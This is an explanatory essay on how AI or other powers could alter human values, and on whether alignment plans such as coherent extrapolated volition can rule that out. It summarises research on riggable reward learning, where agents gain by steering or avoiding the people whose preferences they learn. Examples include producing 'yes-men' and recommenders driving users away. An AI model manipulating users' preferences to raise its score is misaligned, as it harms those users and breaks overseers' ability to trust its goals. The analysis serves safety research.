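# How AI or other powers could alter human values, and whether alignment plans can rule it out

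## Two ways to close the gap between AI and human values

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make systems pursue what people want and value. It is usually understood as adjusting the AI to fit human values, which are treated as fixed. *The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024), for example, uses Wikipedia's description of the field's aim, which is to "steer AI systems toward" the goals, preferences and ethical principles of a person or group.

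In its plainest sense, alignment is agreement between what an AI system pursues and what people value. That agreement can come about because engineers changed the AI or because people's values changed, and both count as alignment under this definition.

This matters because human values change, and several proposals for making powerful AI safe would have it take its goals from those values. If the AI, a government or a company can change the values first, the system may end up faithfully serving values that were deliberately instilled in people. Whether any plan can rule that out without also forbidding people to change their minds is an open problem.

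### The paperclip case

The novelist Karl von Wendt illustrates the difficulty in a very short story based on a stock example in the field, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which is powerful enough to turn the world into them. People usually resist and lose, but in von Wendt's version nobody resists because the machine has talked humanity into worshipping the paperclip. It asks the last person left whether he will give up his life so that paperclips can fill the universe. He sincerely agrees and gladly drinks what is in the cup.

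Compare the two sides before and after. At the start the machine wants paperclips and people want to live, which is as bad a case of misalignment as one could ask for. At the end the machine wants exactly what it always wanted, and so do the people. The gap has closed, and anyone applying the plain definition would have to record a success. (Once the last man has drunk, there is nobody left to agree or disagree, and the definition does not handle that any better.)

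People can come to want their own deaths for reasons that outsiders find absurd. In 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves, believing that a spacecraft was trailing the comet Hale-Bopp. But they were a small group that had chosen to join, so they are weak evidence that everyone could be brought to want the same. The scenario does not need to be likely, though, because it is meant to test a definition. The definition fails just as badly when the change is mild, as when the users of a news service slowly come to prefer whatever is cheapest to produce.

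The obvious fix is to require that the AI move toward people's values, as Wikipedia's word "steer" already implies. This tells engineers what to do, but it helps them less when they check the result, because comparing a system's behaviour with what people approve of today doesn't show which of the two changed to match the other. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) raises this objection to any approach that aims only to satisfy the preferences people express. It says such an approach "cannot distinguish" a system that respects human agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what people want.

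A little algebra makes the point exact. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of people who each have a personal AI assistant. A user's values are a point V in a space of several dimensions, the assistant's model of those values is another point M, and the alignment error is the distance between them. At each step the assistant updates its model by closing a share λ of the gap. The user, under the assistant's influence, closes a share α from the other side:

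M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t))

The full model also moves the user through random exploration, the pull of neighbours, and learning from the surroundings. Leave those aside and subtract the first line from the second:

V(t+1) − M(t+1) = (1 − α − λ)(V(t) − M(t))

How fast the gap closes depends only on the sum of the two rates. Suppose a single value runs from 0 to 10, with the user at 0 and the assistant's model of her at 10. If λ is 0.3 and α is 0.1, the gap shrinks from 10 to 6 to 3.6, and the two eventually meet at 2.5, fairly close to where the user began. If the rates are swapped, the gap shrinks through the same numbers, but the two meet at 7.5. Someone who watched only the alignment error couldn't tell an assistant that learned about its user from one that changed her values. In this setup the assistant builds M from the user's own past, so it pulls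 her back toward her earlier values, but the arithmetic would be the same if it pulled her toward an alien goal of its own.

Changes on the human side can be harmless or even beneficial. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed over 400 papers and concluded that much of the field treats alignment as static and one-way. They proposed adding a second half, "Aligning Humans to AI", which means helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI systems. Someone who learns that chatbots invent references and starts checking them has adapted in this sense, changing her beliefs and habits but not her values.

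*Co-Alignment* (2025) goes further by making mutual adaptation the goal, with a mathematical budget that limits the adaptation. It reports a 46% improvement in what it calls synergy, but the tests used surrogates, and trials on human subjects are still to come. It concedes that a technical budget does not settle how much an AI should influence human thinking.

### Changing who counts

Another route is to change whose values count, without changing the AI or anyone's values. Suppose ten people vote on what an AI is doing, and six object. If three of the objectors lose their vote, the AI has a majority of four to three, though nobody has changed their mind. Adding voters who approve also works, which becomes a practical worry if minds can one day be copied.

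Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 91% named no specific group of humans whose values the AI should follow. Shen and colleagues mention end users, developers, technology firms, professional communities, governments and legislatures as candidates, and these groups want different things.

In *AI Alignment or Human Alignment?*, Nahra imagines "Fakebook", a social network in 2034 run by an AI whose goal is to maximise profit at any cost. The AI leaves fake profiles in place, including those that criminals use, because removing them would not be profitable. Nahra grants that this AI is aligned with human values, since shareholders and chief executives are human, but denies that profit at any cost could be a value of humanity. The AI can be aligned in this narrow sense without changing anyone's values,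 because only a few people's values are counted.

### Values, preferences and volition

Anyone who claims that an AI has changed what people want has to specify what kind of wanting they mean, and researchers in the field are careless about this. Smart and colleagues found that 79% of the papers they reviewed neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in. Their sample somewhat exaggerates the use of preferences, because they drew it from papers citing four well-known works on training AI with human feedback, where one would expect preferences to appear. They also report that 53% of the papers treated values as static, but that figure deserves little weight because their own readers agreed on this question only 51% of the time.

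The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison, in which a person prefers X to Y. Preferences depend partly on beliefs. A woman who thinks that fluoride prevents cavities may prefer fluoride toothpaste, and if she stops believing it, she may well drop the preference while still caring about her teeth. Preferences of this kind also depend on values, which are what a person holds important for its own sake.

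Kanwal and Tran use "preference" more broadly and divide it into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. This division is useful because the layers can conflict. A man may want to keep scrolling tonight but also want to be someone who reads books, and a system that helps him keep scrolling is not obviously serving him.

A third notion, volition, comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known the facts, and Yudkowsky calls this want his volition. The informed Fred differs only slightly from the actual Fred. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a powerful AI would extrapolate much further, for all of humankind,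 and act where the resulting wishes agree.

Fred's case also shows the difference between informing someone and changing what they care about. Yudkowsky says a helper might advise Fred, open the boxes for him, hand him box B, or even sneak the diamond into box A, all of which leave Fred wanting a diamond. A sufficiently persuasive helper could instead make Fred stop caring about diamonds and delight in empty boxes. Fred would then be thrilled to get box A, as he asked, and judged by his satisfaction, this is as good as giving him the diamond.

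The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates the two processes. A person's preference can change because her beliefs changed or because her basic evaluations did. This distinction matters a great deal for what follows, but it does not by itself separate good influence from bad. For example, lying to Fred about which box holds the diamond changes only his beliefs, not his values, but it does not help him.

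We also can't always tell which process has occurred. Suppose a man learns how slaughterhouses operate and gives up meat. He may have always cared about suffering and only learned where it happens, or he may have come to value something new, and he may not know which himself. Kanwal and Tran would add that he may have had no settled view to discover, because people form many of their preferences while acting, choosing and answering questions.

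### Powers other than AI

This applies to influence from people and institutions as well as from AI. Governments shape what people care about through schools, companies through advertising and product design, and religious and political movements through recruitment. Some of this influence is deliberate and widely accepted. Kanwal and Tran give the examples of moral education and public health campaigns against smoking.

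Small groups and individuals can also change human values. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* gives the silly example of someone who wants to see red vertical stripes near the letter X. That person could design a catchy flag or coin a slang word, and with luck a few more people would come to like such things. The essay argues that many people have a far better chance of slightly changing the world's values than of taking over the world, but it limits this claim to cases where superficial changes are enough.

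AI gives all these actors a stronger tool, and a perfectly obedient AI does not protect people from its owner. In the forum discussion *We're not getting the CEV of humanity even with aligned AI*, one participant expects nearly all the output of aligned AI to serve the people who control it. Another agrees, but thinks markets and regulators will have more say over AI values than developers do. Both offer opinions without data, but they point to a case the paperclip story leaves out, in which one party alters people's values and a separate AI later reads them. For example, a ministry could spend twenty years teaching children to prize obedience, then switch on an honest AI built to serve whatever the population values. The AI would find that people value obedience and would serve that value.

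### Three things "ruling it out" could mean

If an AI's designers promise that their plan excludes closing the gap by altering people, they could mean three different things. Exclusion by definition means that agreement reached in this way does not count as success, which takes only a change of wording. Exclusion by incentive means that the system gains nothing from altering people, because its score does not rise when their preferences change. This is a claim about how the system works. Exclusion in fact means that the alteration will not happen. This is a claim about the world, so it covers accidents and side effects too. If the promise extends to other powers, it also covers whatever a ministry or an advertiser does with the system.

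A plan can remove an AI's incentive to change human values without preventing the change itself, which is what most people would care about. Imagine that a city gives every pupil an AI tutor. The city first surveys parents and writes into the contract that the tutor counts as aligned only if it agrees with the values recorded in that survey. Under this definition, the tutor gains nothing by changing the children's values, because the survey stays the same. But it talks to them for hours every day. It is quick and usually patient, but less so with questions that have no answer, and after ten years the children care less about such questions than their parents did. Nobody planned this or rewarded the tutor for it, and the tutor still counts as aligned under the contract.

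How strictly an alignment plan should rule out changes to human values depends on two questions that von Wendt attached to his story. If everyone truly came to want the paperclips, would that be bad, and if so, why? By then nobody would think it was bad. The objection has to come from people who hold different values now, and it is not obvious why their values should prevail over those of people who come later.

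His other, practical question is how people could define their goals so that a very persuasive AI cannot bend them, while avoiding a value lock-in that they or their descendants might regret. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values becomes permanent and can no longer be corrected. Few Germans today would want their great-grandparents to have locked in the values of 1940. The model by Tomašev and colleagues shows a less obvious form of the same risk. When assistants in the model hold people firmly to a record of their earlier values, the people fail to adapt as the world changes. This happens even though nobody is trying to convert anyone and the assistants are doing what their designers would call staying aligned.

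## How value extrapolation works and where altered people enter it

CEV is a form of value extrapolation, which means working out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, and giving the AI that as its goal. Yudkowsky designed it partly to avoid value lock-in, where programmers write their own moral principles into a powerful AI and so impose them, mistakes included, on everyone who comes later. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online Arbital explainer to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to arrange glorious deaths in battle. Today's programmers may be just as wrong about something. The hope is that even the Greeks could have used extrapolation to get past their own errors.

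Value extrapolation starts with people as they are. If someone has already altered their values, the extrapolation might correct the alteration or preserve it.

### From one person's wishes to humanity's

The AI starts with knowledge of a person's mind, which might come from a complete brain readout or a rougher model. It combines this with what it knows about the world to compute what the person would want. Yudkowsky calls this computation the "dynamic", and in 2004 he described how it works only as "something complicated". He joked that one could imagine the person replaced with a potted plant and decode the waving of its leaves, but that calling this extrapolation would not make it extrapolation.

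He later gave a more mechanical description in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay that compares CEV with theories in moral philosophy. The AI observes someone and builds a model that predicts their decisions. It then separates the basic values in the model from the beliefs about facts, replaces those beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. In Fred's case, the corrected model would choose box B. Yudkowsky expects real models of human decisions to be very messy, so separating values from beliefs would be much harder than it sounds here.

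Besides correcting people's beliefs, the AI would simulate them thinking faster or longer. Someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.

A more demanding condition is that people should be more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that the real reason is that he hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that this hope would grow stronger as he aged. If Fred had less hatred, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

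The AI would also simulate people growing up together, because nobody forms her values alone. Yudkowsky illustrates the whole process as adding new knowledge to a person's mind, having her sit and think for a year, or seeing what her opinions would be after fifty years of growing up.

The further the AI extrapolates, the less anyone should trust the result. Yudkowsky proposed some rough measures of this problem. *Spread* is unpredictability, for example when the best prediction is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone told him the facts, so the distance is short. He would need long education and argument before a medium-distance wish seemed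 obvious, and a long-distance wish would be incomprehensible to him.

The AI then compares everyone's extrapolated wishes and acts where they strongly agree. Yudkowsky calls this agreement coherence, and it depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. According to Arbital, nearly everyone would probably agree on not being turned into paperclips but not on pizza toppings, so the AI would prevent the first and not intervene in the second. Yudkowsky expected extrapolated wishes to agree more than people do today, partly because many quarrels rest on factual mistakes and partly because opposing hatreds cancel out while goodwill adds up. If humanity's wishes still proved too chaotic, the AI should shut down or call a programmer rather than guess.

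Yudkowsky also meant CEV to be replaceable. He calls it an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what procedure people would want instead. The answer might be a better method of extrapolation, a legislature, or no AI at all. The programmers therefore don't have to get everything right at first, but their starting point must be good enough to improve on. Yudkowsky admitted that different acceptable starting definitions might settle into different final ones, each the best by its own standard, but he was content with that as long as life under them was good. His position is easier to accept if the starting points differ by accident than if someone picked one on purpose.

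### Where tampering can enter

The simplest target is the state of people's minds when the AI reads them. If a ministry spent twenty years teaching children to prize obedience, as in the earlier example, a readout of their minds as adults would show the result. CEV would not have to take this at face value, since Yudkowsky lets the AI examine the history of Fred's mind as well as its present state. But CEV excludes the murder because Fred himself would repudiate it, by ideals he already holds. If he had no such ideals, knowing where his hatred came from would not be enough to exclude the murder. Someone who wanted an alteration to survive extrapolation would therefore change people's ideals along with their desires, so that they were glad to have changed.

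Tampering can also exploit the coherence test. In Yudkowsky's scheme, opposition counts for less when the opponents are muddled. A government that cannot convert a stubborn minority might only need to confuse it, so that its members half want what they object to. (Yudkowsky had second thoughts about these weighting rules before he finished the paper, and left open whether they belong in the initial dynamic.)

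Changing which minds the AI reads is another way to influence the extrapolation. The extrapolation base consists of the set of minds and their state when the AI reads them. Arbital's version includes all living humans, so adding or removing people would alter the result.

Values could also be altered, less obviously, during the simulated growth. The simulated people influence one another, and some ideas spread because they are catchy. Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would leave out the worst of these, such as the most appealing trash-talk television, but choosing which influences to leave out is already a judgement about values. Whoever writes the simulation also affects the outcome, even unintentionally, by deciding what the simulated people learn and whom they meet. Arbital warns that programmers who look inside the algorithm could come across material that hacks their minds. The simulated people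 meet the same material first and are probably vulnerable to it too.

### The order-of-evaluation problem

To protect people from choices they will regret, the AI has to predict what they will later value. But its actions will be among the strongest influences on those values, so the prediction and the choice of action depend on each other. In 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that he was still pondering this "order-of-evaluation problem", meaning which question the AI should answer first so that the calculation does not loop forever.

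Suppose an AI is deciding whether to give every child an artificial companion. If it does, the children grow up attached to their companions and approve of the decision as adults. If it doesn't, they grow up finding the idea creepy and approve of that decision too. An AI that considers only whether future people would endorse its choice can't decide this way, because they would endorse either one. If it had its own reason to prefer the companions, it could hand them out and later cite people's approval as justification.

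Arbital gives two reasons not to ask the AI what civilisation will think in a thousand years and act on that now. First, the AI itself affects what civilisation comes to think. Second, leaving out the AI's influence would not make the forecast trustworthy, because people left to themselves might accidentally bliss themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. They might well approve of the result, but nobody today would have much reason to follow their advice.

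Arbital proposes instead to specify which changes count as progress, such as those that come from learning facts, considering more arguments, or understanding oneself better. The AI would follow these changes in a model of people rather than forecast actual history, so most of its real influence on people would not affect the answer.

Some of the loop remains, because simulated people can reason about what will happen to their conclusions. Arbital describes a safeguard that would use the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to approve or reject the result for humanity as a whole. If any simulated person worries about this check, the AI is to delete the worry. Deleting a concern from someone's mind is a strange way to find out what she wants, but the worry could otherwise distort the conclusions being checked.

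Asking how you would define wisdom if you were wiser is circular, because the question relies on the word it is supposed to define. Yudkowsky's own solution is to proceed in rounds. You ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then how that improved self would define it, and so on until the answers stop changing. In Yudkowsky's image, the extrapolation climbs a mountain "from the foothills of your current self". Because each round builds on the one before, any alteration made to you before the first round is part of the starting point for all of them.

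### Would a saint and a sinner agree?

Some defenders of CEV reply that the starting point should hardly matter, because the process draws on human nature, the needs and dispositions that almost everyone shares. A saint and a sinner should then end up with the same considered wishes, and so should citizens of a free country and of a dictatorship. They think good extrapolation would undo manipulation just as it undoes Fred's mistake about the boxes.

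This is plausible when the manipulation worked through false beliefs. Imagine two versions of a woman named Anna, each scored from 0 to 10 on how much she values obedience. Ordinary Anna scores 3. Altered Anna, whom the ministry raised, scores 8. If altered Anna values obedience only because her teachers told her, falsely, that disobedient countries always fall into civil war, learning the truth may be enough to bring her score close to ordinary Anna's.

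Suppose she has come to value obedience for its own sake. The result depends on how arguments affect her. They might affect everyone the same way, so that each round of reflection moves Anna halfway toward 2 whatever she currently values. Or their effect might depend on what she already values, so that each round moves her halfway toward 2 if she is below 5 and halfway toward 9 if she is above 5.

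| | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Ends near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Anna, under either rule | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Altered Anna, same force for everyone | 8 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Altered Anna, force depends on her values | 8 | 8.5 | 8.75 | 9 |

Under the last rule, she ends up more devoted to obedience than the ministry left her. The numbers are invented and cannot establish which rule describes real people. But ordinary Anna follows the same path under both rules, so engineers could test a method on unaltered people, get sensible results every time, and still not know whether it would repair an altered person. A small difference in the size of the alteration can also matter a great deal. Reflection would erase a change from 3 to 4.9, but it would amplify a change from 3 to 5.1 until the value reached 9.

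Yudkowsky discusses a similar case in his comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him the drug. He would rather have the AI model how his current values judge the experiences he might have. This protects him if the AI reads his mind while he is sober, but once he is addicted, his current values are the addict's. Many addicts wish they didn't want the drug, and the condition about being the people we wish we were would help them. Altered Anna wishes she were even more obedient, so the same condition makes things worse for her. Yudkowsky also gives people a say over which of their desires should count, and she might use it to exclude her remaining doubts.

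A procedure that used only inborn dispositions would be harder to manipulate. But it would have to set aside everything people learned from their culture, including the conviction that slavery is wrong, and depend on the simulated growth to restore the good parts.

A bad result would also be hard to catch by inspection. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. He also pointed out that an American of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge's horror might therefore be a response to moral progress. A judge educated by the ministry, meanwhile, might not be horrified by a world of perfect obedience.

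### Objections from moral philosophy

Philosophers raised related doubts about "full information" accounts of what is good for a person years before Yudkowsky proposed CEV. These accounts hold that a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully grasped, in intellect and imagination, her situation and the ways her life might go (Norlin 1995). Part of their appeal, according to Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), is that if my good depends on something in me, it is less puzzling why I should care about it. But this dependence also means that anyone who can change what is in me could change what the account counts as good for me.

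Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. His argument, as set out in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, starts from the claims that some lives can be judged only by living them and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Suppose an idealised adviser has to compare life as a nun with life as a gambler. If she lives as a nun first, that will affect how she experiences gambling, and she might judge both lives differently if she gambled first.

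Sobel considers giving the adviser amnesia after each life and restoring all her memories at the end. But she would then look back from a standpoint she didn't have in any of those lives. Remembering life as a gambler while also remembering life in a convent may be quite unlike having been a gambler. The process might also drive her insane or, even if it didn't, leave her too different from the original person to speak for that person. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations removed by idealisation "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

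If the order of experiences can change the verdict, whoever sets the order has some control over the verdict, and can use that control without telling the simulated person anything false. Altered Anna's real upbringing also put her experiences in an order, since she heard the case for obedience first and kept hearing it for twenty years.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices, such as between a religious and a secular life, where each path would make us a different person with different loves and hates. According to Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati objects that the full information account identifies a person with her current motivational system, so it cannot properly address what kind of person she should be, because her ideals may conflict with that system. Beaulieu replies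 that we can treat the ideals as part of the system. CEV does something similar when it takes account of the people we wish we were. This helps Fred, whose ideals oppose his hatred, but not the altered Anna, whose ideals came from the ministry along with her desires.

How much these objections damage CEV is debatable. The philosophers' theories try to define what is good for a person, so they need an acceptable answer in every case. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* argues that CEV only has to help an AI learn people's values accurately enough to lead to a good future. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate over Sobel's paper, adds that his argument assumes a judge who never errs, a standard no moral system could meet. It also reports Anton Tupa's view that a judge can assess a life from facts about it, without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. These are good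 replies to the complaint that extrapolation would be imprecise, but they are weaker against deliberate tampering, which produces errors in one direction.

The most useful suggestion in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* is a parliament of selves, adapted from an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of one person, starting from different times in her life and following different paths, and let some of them vote and trade. If the order of experiences matters, the versions disagree, and the AI can see the disagreement instead of relying on whichever version it happened to simulate. Versions from before an alteration could outvote those from after it, but only if the AI has good information about the earlier person and gives those versions enough seats. If the ministry reached Anna when she was four, there may be no earlier self with developed views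 on obedience.

### CEV as a second step

When Yudkowsky called his essay "already obsolete" in the essay itself, he meant that he had been mixing up two uses of CEV, as a way to ask people what future they want and as a description of a future they might live in. Some readers have taken the remark as disowning CEV. Arbital still presents CEV as the ideal goal for a superintelligence, provided its builders are extremely confident they can align it with a very complicated target.

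It does not expect them to have that confidence the first time. CEV gives an AI an open-ended mission and a goal that refers back to itself. Even a phrase like "know more" seems to depend on human values, so engineers might first have to build an AI that understands what people mean and then tell it to carry out CEV. Arbital recommends that the first very powerful AI do a limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger, and suggests CEV as a possible goal for the second.

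Yudkowsky sounded even more doubtful in a note he added in 2023. Thomas Cederborg had found that if each member of Bostrom's parliament has a chance of becoming dictator when negotiations fail, a small group that truly wanted to harm others could extort everyone else. Yudkowsky agreed, and wrote that humans at their present level of intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV, even with a long time to deliberate.

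Others still defend CEV as a method rivals could agree on in advance. Arbital compares such rivals to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but accept the same experiment to settle it. It notes that agreement is easier before anyone has seen the result. But a government that has spent twenty years shaping its population's values may already have a fair idea of what CEV would produce, and could be one of its strongest supporters for that reason.

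Leaving CEV to a second AI also changes the people it would start from, because they will have lived with the first AI, perhaps for years, before the second one reads their minds.

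## Why an AI that learns preferences can gain by changing them

The first AI could change those people without anyone intending it. Many AI systems learn what people want while they act, and designers reward them for satisfying the preferences they learn. If some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, such a system scores higher when people have the easy ones.

Suppose an AI serves a person who will come to want either A or B, each with probability one half. The AI can score 10 if she wants A, but only 2 if she wants B. If it waits to find out and then serves her, it scores 6 on average. If it can steer her to A and loses 1 point by doing so, it scores 9 every time. The AI gains from steering her as long as it loses less than 4 points in the process. Even an unreliable nudge can help. Raising the probability of A from 50% to 60% adds 0.8 to the average score, so the AI gains if it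 loses less than 0.8 points by nudging her.

The AI in this example has an incentive for influence, which means that changing people's preferences raises its score. It can learn to do this without disliking B or having a plan, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. A system that tries things more or less at random can find that steering people's preferences raises its score and keep doing it.

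The incentive would disappear if the score depended on what she would have wanted without interference. If A is worth nothing to someone who would have wanted B, steering earns 10 half the time and nothing the other half. After subtracting 1 for steering, the average is 4, less than the 6 for waiting. Designers still have to build an AI whose score works this way.

### Rigging and influence

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues worked out mathematically when this kind of steering is possible. They call everything the AI does and observes from start to finish a history. They define a learning process as a rule that takes a complete history and gives a probability for each goal, or "reward function", that the AI might be meant to pursue. This definition is broad enough to include writing a goal on a piece of paper and then reading it back.

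Rigging means steering such a process toward a result that suits the learner. A process is unriggable if the AI's choice of actions makes no difference to the result on average. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate goals after history h, weighted by their probabilities, and let π be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. The process is unriggable if the sum over all complete histories

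Σ P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy, and stays so from any later point in the interaction. In the example with A and B, waiting gives an even mixture of the two goals while steering gives pure A, so that process is riggable. Honest inquiry doesn't behave like this. Looking at a coin that someone has already tossed will make you certain of heads or certain of tails, but you can't look at it in a way that makes heads more likely.

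Uninfluenceable learning is stricter, because the AI must be learning about a fact that its own actions cannot change. The right goal R depends only on which possible world μ the AI is in, and the history serves purely as evidence about that:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent which career to follow and accepts the answer. Banking scores 10 and medicine scores 1. If the child knows that her parents agree, but not which career they favour, the process is uninfluenceable, because either parent will reveal the same existing fact. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", the process is riggable, because she can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

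Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child can't improve her chances of hearing "banker", so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because if the parents disagree, her choice of whom to ask determines which career is right.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, since nobody can expect evidence about a fixed fact to move their opinion in a known direction. The converse holds only in a weaker sense. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour, but it may require extra possible worlds and some very odd goals. In the example of the independent parents, the construction uses goals that neither parent had in mind. If both would say "banker", the goal is one and a half times the banker's score minus half the doctor's. If they would disagree,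 it is an even mixture of the two. When the mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely, and their goals average to exactly the banker's goal.

An unriggable process can also go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an AI plays chess as white or black, and the AI's goal is for its own side to win. The AI can reverse this goal before the toss, so that it scores by losing. The chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" is one half in either case, so the process is unriggable. The AI reverses its goal anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A system with many users could do something similar by swapping two users' preferences, so that each wanted what was easier to give that user, while the population averages stayed the same.

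A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that scores worse under every goal it might learn. Suppose the child knows what each parent will say, and asking her mother costs 1 whichever career is right. She still asks her mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 she would get after asking her father. Yet asking her father would have scored higher if we judge both choices as a banker would, and also if we judge both as a doctor would. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process produces a guaranteed loss like this under some relabelling of its goals.

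They also trained simple software agents on a grid of twelve squares, with money to the north (worth 10 to a banker), a stethoscope to the south (worth 1 to a doctor) and a parent on either side. Each move took 0.1 off the agent's score. The standard agent adopted the first answer it heard as its goal. For comparison, they trained an agent whose goal was whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her, whether or not it did. They treated her answer as correct.

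| What the agent knows | What the standard agent learns to do | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Comparison agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then back to the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
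| Both will say the same, but not which | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent could predict their answer. But the rules let it count half of the banker's reward as long as it didn't ask, so it avoided the parents. A shop's AI assistant could similarly learn never to ask customers whether they want to cancel. Avoiding the question doesn't change what people want, but it keeps the system's goal from following what they want.

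### Yes-men and engineered fanatics

An AI that could rig its learning by changing people might turn them into engineered fanatics or yes-men, two types that Armstrong contrasts in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. A fanatic has one fixed goal, which the AI gave him because it is easy to score on. A yes-man agrees to whatever the AI suggests.

Armstrong assumes a naive version of the instruction to satisfy human preferences, in which the AI earns points for achieving a goal if the human agrees to it. If goal A is worth 10 points and goal B is worth 2, the AI does best when everyone is a fanatic about A. But scores for different goals have no natural common unit, so a programmer could just as reasonably have multiplied every score for B by ten. B would then be worth 20 points, and the AI would do best when everyone is a fanatic about B.

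In this example, the rescaling makes no difference if the AI can't influence people. Once a person has settled on A or B, the AI does as well as it can on that goal, however large the numbers are. Armstrong hoped to use this as a test for manipulation. If an arbitrary change of units changes what people end up wanting, the AI must be shaping their preferences rather than learning them.

The test fails when the AI can produce yes-men. A yes-man will agree to A when A scores higher and to B when B does, so he is useful to the AI under either scale. Rescaling therefore doesn't change the kind of person the AI would produce, and a wide range of instructions would lead it to produce the same kind. Armstrong concluded that the idea fails for this reason. Yes-men might also be harder to notice than fanatics, because none of them would demand anything unusual.

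### What uninfluenceable learning leaves open

Intuition is a surprisingly poor guide to whether a learning process can be rigged. *Learning and manipulating learning*, an informal account of the same results, describes an AI that wants to find out whether humans prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. A process in which the AI carefully works out which guard is truthful and takes his answer as final can be rigged, even though it sounds responsible. If the AI is almost sure that the truthful guard will say "cake", and death is easier to provide, it can stop investigating just short of certainty or force him to say "death". Picking a guard at random and believing him immediately counts as proper learning, even though he may be the liar. The mathematical conditions rule out certain ways of learning, but they don't ensure that the AI learns the right thing.

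Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so an uninfluenceable one has to be worked out rigorously in advance. If its designers make a mistake about what it should learn from, they can't simply correct it later, which is uncomfortably close to value lock-in. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to modify.

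There may also be no suitable fact to learn. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an earlier note on the definition, one participant argues that people already have narrow values, such as having a nice time, but that preferences about the distant future detailed enough to act on would appear only after long reflection. Another replies that those preferences must already be implicit in the workings of the brain, because otherwise no one would care how the reflection came out. If the first participant is right, an AI can learn what someone likes for dinner in an uninfluenceable way, but not what she wants for humanity in a thousand years, because somebody has to guide the reflection that produces the answer.

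A long comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* raises a more basic objection. An AI might have the fixed goal of making its human teacher smile. Nothing it does can change this goal, so its learning process is trivially uninfluenceable, but it still has an incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes him smile. Preventing an AI from influencing its own goal doesn't stop it from manipulating the people whose reactions it is scored on. This objection applies to many existing systems, because a recommender, the software that chooses which articles or videos to show someone, typically has a fixed goal such as clicks.

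### Recommenders with simulated users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions, by making its users more predictable, or by driving unpredictable users away. Driving users away changes whose preferences count without changing anyone's mind.

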